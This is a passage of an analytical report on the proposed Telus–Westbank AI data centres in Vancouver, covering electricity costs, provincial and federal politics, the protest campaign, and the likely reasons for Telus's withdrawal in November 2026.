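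BC Hydro produces most of its electricity from its own dams, and a provincial regulator reviews its rates, which are based mainly on its costs. A new data centre does not make power from existing dams more expensive. It can still raise bills, though more slowly, if BC Hydro has to build or buy new supply that costs more than the data centre pays, leaving other customers to cover the difference. Some American states regulate utilities the same way, and customers there face the same risk.

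As a rough estimate, if new power cost $90 per megawatt-hour and the standard industrial rate were $70, supplying 85 MW all year would leave a shortfall of about $15 million. These prices are illustrative, not BC Hydro's. Spread over the roughly 50,000 gigawatt-hours BC Hydro sells each year, that shortfall would cost a typical home about $3.50 a year. If data centres took the full 400 MW and paid the minimum 10 percent premium, the shortfall would be about $46 million, or $11 per home.

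Rieder's "no" was therefore too absolute, but the Telus project alone was unlikely to cause bill increases like those in the United States. It might have lowered other customers' bills slightly if BC Hydro had surplus power to sell and Telus's payments helped cover the fixed costs of dams and power lines. The risk of higher bills grows with the number of data centres, which is a good reason for a provincial limit.

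Who pays for **grid upgrades** is harder to assess. Utilities generally charge a large customer for the line to its own site, but other customers may share the cost of strengthening the wider grid. In the competition, BC Hydro estimates the cost of this strengthening and counts it against a bid. The applicant can offset it by offering a higher price or larger cuts in its electricity use. A project that needs expensive upgrades is therefore less likely to win, but the winner may still not pay their full cost.

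The exempt part of the Telus project did not go through this scoring either. Councillor Sean Orr had asked what upgrades it needed and who would pay for them, but Rieder's published answers did not cover these points.

### The Greens' call for a provincial moratorium

When Lowan called for a moratorium in May, she said no working British Columbian would ask the government for "more AI data centres". She accused the government of a "build-first, regulate-later" approach, according to the BC Greens. This criticism was not quite fair on electricity, since the province had passed Bill 31 six months earlier, but it was more accurate on water and noise.

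Lowan later extended the idea to storage data centres. A developer plans one of nearly 200,000 square feet in Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, and she told the local radio station 102.3 The Wave that governments should "pump the brakes" on both AI and storage centres. She argued that the province had left cities with social costs they could not afford, making them dependent on companies promising revenue and jobs.

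There is a practical case for covering both AI and conventional data centres. The Martlet reported that the Nanaimo building could use up to 69,000 litres of water a day without running AI, about three-quarters of the amount Telus's figures imply for the two Vancouver sites. Under the provincial definition, a conventional data centre can devote almost 10 percent of its electricity to AI. But hospitals, banks and governments need somewhere to keep their records, and a long pause on storage could leave them with fewer Canadian options.

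The province could have imposed a moratorium fairly easily. Phan Nay reported that Bill 31 lets it stop utilities from supplying data centres, so it could have reduced the limits to zero by regulation. It would still have had to decide whether to cancel BC Hydro's existing commitments, including the 85 MW for Telus. A moratorium on grid power alone could also encourage developers to generate their own, possibly from gas, an option BLG discusses for projects that can't get power from BC Hydro.

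Eby's remark that rules were in place was the closest thing to a government reply during the summer, and it implied that he saw no need for a pause. By October, his New Democratic Party (NDP) was campaigning on data centre policies. Lowan said the policies did not go far enough and that the public must help decide whether projects go ahead, according to The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026). The Greens had promised to block new data centres until the province tightened its regulations.

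### A Conservative government

The B.C. Conservatives under Lorne Doerkson defeated the governing NDP in a provincial election on 24 October 2026, a week after Vancouver's municipal election. Eby had called the election two years early. By the next morning, the Conservatives had won or were leading in about 64 of the 93 seats, the NDP in about 27 and the Greens in two (The Canadian Press, *Lorne Doerkson leads B.C. Conservatives to power with thumping two-thirds majority*, 2026). Eby announced his resignation as NDP leader. Lowan won a seat on Vancouver Island.

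The Greens can now argue for a moratorium in the legislature, but two members cannot pass one against a large majority.

The new government's position on AI data centres remains unclear. Doerkson promised to "supercharge" the economy, which could equally mean making more electricity available to data centres or keeping it for mines and gas plants, as the NDP's rules do. The change of government did not cancel the limits behind Eby's assurance about "rules in place," but the new cabinet can amend the regulation without passing another law.

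### Ottawa's targets and money

The 2026 federal AI strategy, which targets at least 850 MW of data centres by 2030, also includes a $500-million fund to invest in Canadian AI companies, Phan Nay reported. The fund is for companies that develop or sell AI, not specifically for data centres, though some of those companies could become data centre customers.

Separate money is available for the buildings and computers. Solomon's department told Phan Nay that it had committed $925.6 million to large-scale sovereign AI infrastructure. The government has also allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal corporation that helps finance public infrastructure, to invest in AI data centres and the energy systems that serve them.

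A federal budget set a target of 500 MW of new domestic processing capacity, according to Galea and Castaldo. They did not explain how this relates to the 850 MW in the strategy, so the two figures may overlap and should not be added together. The budget proposed to encourage construction through offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy some of a data centre's capacity, and backstops, in which it may underwrite the debt. With a backstop, taxpayers could bear part of the loss if too few customers appear.

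The two Vancouver data centres would have supplied about 126 MW, or 15 percent of the federal target of 850 MW. They would have helped, but Ottawa could reach its target without them. The larger of the two projects that received grid capacity in Alberta needs 970 MW, which is more than the federal target, although a project of that size would not necessarily count as sovereign. British Columbia's own limits also make it an unlikely place for most of the new capacity.

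### How federal politicians answered the protesters

After the first march, Solomon's office defended the federal plan, telling Phan Nay that AI computing was becoming "core national infrastructure" and that Canadians should control where sensitive data is stored, who can access it and which laws apply. It said the programme was "not just about who can build the biggest data centre" and that any support would have to bring "clear public value".

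The office's assessment criteria included a credible energy plan and benefits to Canadian companies and researchers, but not consultation with neighbours. The criteria would bind Telus only if the two sides signed an agreement that included them.

Taleeb Noormohamed, the Vancouver MP who assists Solomon, was blunter when he addressed the opposition in June. "Data centres are getting built," he told Phan Nay, adding that the Vancouver sites were being held to a high environmental standard. It is unclear which standard he meant. The federal government had not agreed on any terms with Telus, and the province had no special limits on data centres' water use. The strictest environmental condition was a waste heat requirement that city staff had proposed for Mount Pleasant, but council had not adopted it.

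When Telus withdrew in November, Solomon's office referred questions about the project to the company, Galea and Castaldo reported. The office described the memorandum of understanding as a framework for exploring more computing capacity and said the government was still focused on building that capacity in Canada.

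## Why did Telus withdraw, and how much did the protests count?

Telus confirmed in mid-November 2026 that it had left both Vancouver projects, but it did not say why. An anonymous source blamed a lack of local support. By then Telus also had a new chief executive, a falling share price and a different plan for its data centre business. The protests probably influenced the decision, but the June march was one part of a larger campaign and probably had little effect on its own.

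### The campaign after June

No AI Vancouver held its third large demonstration on Sunday 26 July, five days after council called off the Mount Pleasant hearing. This time people stayed outside the Art Gallery instead of marching. Guerric Haché told Daily Hive that the group wanted to connect participants and explain next steps "as we reorient towards the election". The group also wanted to show politicians that they faced an "electoral risk" if they would not commit to pausing hyperscale data centres.

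Haché called AI data centres "dead weight to a city" because they employ fewer people than offices and bring fewer customers to nearby businesses. Haché also said they were already costing taxpayers money through federal investment, but Ottawa had not committed any money to this project.

The organiser complained more broadly that distant executives and politicians were making decisions for communities. In Haché's view, the data centres had become "a local, tangible symbol of democratic erosion". This helps explain why Telus's promises about cooling and waste heat had not calmed the opposition, since better equipment would not have given residents more say.

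The issue remained part of the election campaign. In September, candidates discussed AI, housing and the arts with the crowd at a packed drag venue in Mount Pleasant (Fuller, 2026, *At Vancouver's Queer Town Hall Under a Disco Ball*).

The 3 October march was planned to run in roughly the opposite direction to June's. Ecosocialists Vancouver posted a schedule that began with sign-making and candidates' speeches at Jonathan Rogers Park, in Mount Pleasant, followed by a two-hour walk to the Art Gallery. No AI Vancouver called the date an international day of protest against AI.

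Neither the organisers nor the press seem to have published a crowd count for the July rally or the October march. Daily Hive forecast "hundreds" for July. Emily Lowan, the provincial Green leader, said in November that thousands had taken to the streets since the announcement. That is plausible, because the May and June marches drew about 1,500 between them, including people who attended both. But without later figures, it is unclear whether the movement was still growing when Telus withdrew.

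### What the companies announced

A reporter sent both companies questions on 13 November, and they confirmed the split in reply. Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* appeared the next day. The news came out because the reporter asked, so Telus may have decided weeks earlier.

Telus said it had "decided not to proceed with co-developing" the two data centres with Westbank. On 15 November its spokesperson Richard Gilhooley confirmed this to Galea and Castaldo, again without giving a reason. He said the company was still expanding in Kamloops and looking for new partners and locations, because demand at its existing facilities was growing.

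The two Vancouver buildings accounted for about 126 of the 151 MW in the original plan, so Telus gave up more than four-fifths of the capacity it had announced in May.

The federal memorandum had no final terms when Telus withdrew. Telus told Daily Hive it was still working with Ottawa and the province and aligning its plans with the federal programme, so the talks seem to have continued without the Vancouver sites. Westbank's new partner would presumably need its own memorandum.

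Westbank said it was going ahead with a new partnership, which it promised to announce in the coming months. Riehl (2026) reported in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* that Westbank told BetaKit it had already chosen its partners, that they were Canadian and that they "will meet sovereignty requirements". Until the announcement, outsiders cannot check who owns the partners, whether they have run a data centre before or who their customers would be. Jäger (2026) reported in *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver* that Westbank had not given new opening dates.

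The new partners may also face stricter conditions than Telus did. On 18 November, council ordered staff to develop an assessment requirement, and six days later MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* (2026) reported that the city was considering tighter oversight of new projects.

### Possible reasons for the withdrawal

Telus has not publicly named any of the causes below. Reporters mentioned some of them as background without saying that they caused the withdrawal.

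| Possible cause | Who raised it | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local opposition | Anonymous source in The Globe and Mail | The source said it made Telus reconsider | One unnamed person, whose role is unknown |
| Delayed rezoning | Reporters, as background | Mount Pleasant could not open in 2026 as planned | The downtown site already had its zoning |
| New investment strategy | Galea and Castaldo | The new chief executive favours fibre connections and empty data centre buildings | Telus is still expanding its own data centre in Kamloops |
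| Telus's finances | Riehl | Mounting debt and a lower share price | Telus still wants more data centres |
| Change of chief executive | Daily Hive, Galea and Castaldo | The main promoter retired in June | His successor also supports data centres |
| Westbank's finances | No one, in connection with the withdrawal | Uncertainty over its loans | No evidence that Telus acted on it |
| Power supply | No one | The downtown building needed more power than BC Hydro had promised | The first 85 MW was secure |
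| Federal terms | No one | No final agreement or money after six months | Telus is still working with Ottawa |

### Strategy, money and a new chief executive

Darren Entwistle, who announced the project and called the data centres "sexy as hell", retired at the end of June after 26 years as Telus's chief executive. His successor, Victor Dodig, who had run the bank CIBC, took over within days of the June march. A change in Telus's behaviour after June could therefore be due to the protests, the new leadership or both.

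Dodig still wanted a data centre business, but of a different kind. In September he told investors that Telus would become smaller and less sprawling and would concentrate on telecommunications and digital infrastructure, meaning data centres, according to *Telus Wants to Shrink Itself and Bet Big on Data Centres* (Blake, 2026).

Entwistle planned for Telus to buy the chips for some of the data centres and rent out computing time. Galea and Castaldo reported that some analysts thought this too expensive and risky. The two Vancouver sites were to hold about 63,000 chips. These would cost about $2.5 billion at an illustrative price of $40,000 each, not including networking and cooling equipment. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so customers pay less for older ones, and an operator has only a few years to recover its money. Writing off $2.5 billion over five years would cost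 $500 million a year, whether or not customers rented the chips.

Dodig preferred to use Telus's existing fibre network to connect other companies' data centres. He also told analysts that Telus was assessing a business in data centre "shells", which are buildings with a secured power supply but no computers inside. The tenant buys the chips and takes the risk that they will become outdated.

The Vancouver projects fitted this strategy badly. Westbank was already providing the buildings, and Telus was to equip and operate them, which is the expensive work that a shell business avoids. Telus was also under pressure to save money. It had cut its dividend and was selling companies it had bought earlier. Riehl reported that its debt was mounting and its share price had fallen nearly 25 percent since the start of the year.

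Telus also seems to have become more cautious in Kamloops, which local opposition in Vancouver would not explain. In May, it planned to open an expansion there in late 2026, and press reports put the site's capacity at up to 25 MW. By November, the plan was for 20 MW by the end of 2028. The two figures may describe different stages of construction.

However, the new strategy doesn't fully explain why Telus left. Telus could have stayed as a fibre supplier or bought fewer chips. It is also still looking for sites in British Columbia, so it had some reason to prefer other sites to these two.

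### Westbank, power and Ottawa

Westbank may have been one such reason. On 12 November, the day before Telus confirmed its departure, Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty* reported that Allied Properties was looking for a new chief executive while dealing with falling earnings and debt related to Westbank. Allied has lent Westbank money for the downtown site. A court had also appointed a receiver to take control of another downtown Westbank site on behalf of creditors.

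Westbank's finances may have been the reason Telus withdrew, but no one involved has said so. A company planning to put thousands of expensive chips into a building due in 2029 would want to know that the developer could finish it. Telus said it will not co-develop the sites *with Westbank*, which fits this concern but is also the natural way to describe leaving a partnership.

Power supply is a weaker explanation. BC Hydro had committed the first 85 MW, enough for the opening stages. Telus may have bid unsuccessfully for the rest of the downtown building's power, which can't be ruled out because BC Hydro keeps individual bids private. But that would not explain why Telus also left Mount Pleasant, where 26 MW seems to have been covered.

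The lack of federal money may have mattered more to a company with high debts. Yet Telus left just as Ottawa's support was becoming more concrete. The latest federal budget proposed buying computing capacity or underwriting the debt used to build it. Either would have reduced Telus's risk, so if federal terms had been the main problem, it would have made sense for Telus to wait for the details.

### Local opposition and the delayed rezoning

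Galea and Castaldo's source, whom they described as familiar with the matter, said that Telus had reconsidered because of a lack of local support and that the level of opposition would have made it hard to proceed. The source also said that Telus remained open to future opportunities at the two sites.

This is the most direct evidence about Telus's reasons, and it supports the protesters. The Globe and Mail did not name the source, because the source was not authorised to speak publicly, so readers cannot tell whether that person took part in the decision. Someone close to Telus might also rather blame the neighbours than admit that the company could not afford its plan. But companies do not usually like to suggest that protests can defeat them. Riehl repeated the explanation but attributed it to the same source, so there is only one independent report of it.

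Telus had commercial reasons to care about public opinion, since it sells phone and internet service to households across Vancouver and could have lost customers and goodwill in a long dispute. Westbank's new partners may have less to lose, which would explain how opposition could drive out Telus without stopping the projects. The partners joined after months of protest, so they evidently thought they could still build.

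The delayed rezoning was a practical problem because Telus wanted to open the Mount Pleasant data centre by the end of 2026, and by mid-November council had not set a new hearing date. But the project would almost certainly have missed that target even if council had approved the rezoning on 23 July, since Westbank would have had about five months to complete the waste heat study, get its permits and convert the building.

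The prospects for approval had also worsened. The party that voted down the proposed assessment held a council majority in July but had lost it by November, when councillors were about to consider the plan again. Galea and Castaldo noted that the plan could bring independent environmental assessments and possible fees. Telus's departure became public four weeks after the municipal election and four days before the vote. That timing fits the idea that politics had become a serious obstacle, but it also fits Dodig's review of the business, since he had been in charge for more than four months.

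The most likely explanation combines these causes. Dodig had financial reasons to buy fewer chips, and the Vancouver sites were easy to give up because they faced opposition, had no opening date and depended on a developer with money problems. Telus also withdrew before it had to equip either building. Without the protests, it might still have reduced its role, but it would have had less reason to leave both sites completely.

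### How much did the June march add?

Lowan celebrated the withdrawal and said British Columbians had opposed the data centres "from day one". Ecosocialists Vancouver reposted Galea and Castaldo's article with the comment that protest "can make a difference still!" Neither singled out the June march, nor did the anonymous source.

Much of the opposition was visible before 27 June:

- Telus had publicly defended the project within hours of the May march.
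- City staff had counted about 579 submissions on the Mount Pleasant rezoning by 18 June.
- The Change.org petition had nearly 14,000 signatures by 22 June.

The submissions matter most because they led city staff to recommend a public hearing, and the June march cannot have produced them. Councillors then cancelled the hearing because they were short of time and many people had registered to speak. The march could have encouraged some of those speakers, but COPE was also preparing its members for the hearing, and the July votes attracted attention too.

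Lucy Maloney announced her motion for a pause on 8 July, 11 days after the march. The timing suggests a connection, and Phan Nay's article on the movement that week carried the line "local politicians are listening". But Maloney's published reasons were about gaps in the city's rules, and she could have been working on the motion before the march.

Solomon Yi-Kieran, the COPE candidate who joined the campaign in May, had not expected either of the first two marches to change anything. After council cancelled the hearing, Yi-Kieran said "it shows that turning out works" (Fishman (2026), in *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver*). This change of mind has some value as an honest account from inside the campaign, but Yi-Kieran was judging the delay from outside council and was running for office on the issue.

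Councillor Sean Orr, who also opposed the project's progress through council, attributed the delay mainly to "fortunate timing", because the World Cup break had left council with a backlog of hearings. Without that backlog, council might have heard everyone and voted in July, when supporters of the data centres still had a majority.

The march could also have helped indirectly by keeping the campaign going. It drew more people than the May march, which showed that opponents would turn out again, and it gave organisers another chance to recruit before the council votes and the election. If Telus was watching for signs that the opposition would fade over the summer, the June turnout suggested it would not. There is no direct evidence that Telus's executives saw it that way, and they would have got much the same impression from the submissions, petitions and election campaign.

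### Other data centres that faced protests

In 2026, Manitoba's premier rejected the data centre proposed near Winnipeg after thousands of people signed a petition against it. Public opposition is more directly linked to the outcome there than in Vancouver because an elected leader made the decision. But a premier might have other reasons to refuse such a project, including how much electricity it would take from the provincial utility.

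When a Hamilton committee refused Slate Asset Management's application, the member who moved the refusal cited the public response. A decision-maker's public explanation is much better evidence of cause than a sequence of dates. The refusal may not stand, because Slate appealed.

Repeated protests did not stop Bell's data centre near Regina, which was under construction by October. Looking only at projects that failed would leave out cases like this and make protests seem more effective than they are.

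Projects also fail without any protest. Westbank had already dropped its office tower on the downtown Vancouver site when the market weakened. A developer or tenant can leave a contested project for the same commercial reasons.

A better test would compare how often companies dropped contested and uncontested projects across many proposed data centres. Protesters are more likely to target large projects in cities, though, and companies might abandon those more often anyway because they are more expensive and need more approvals.
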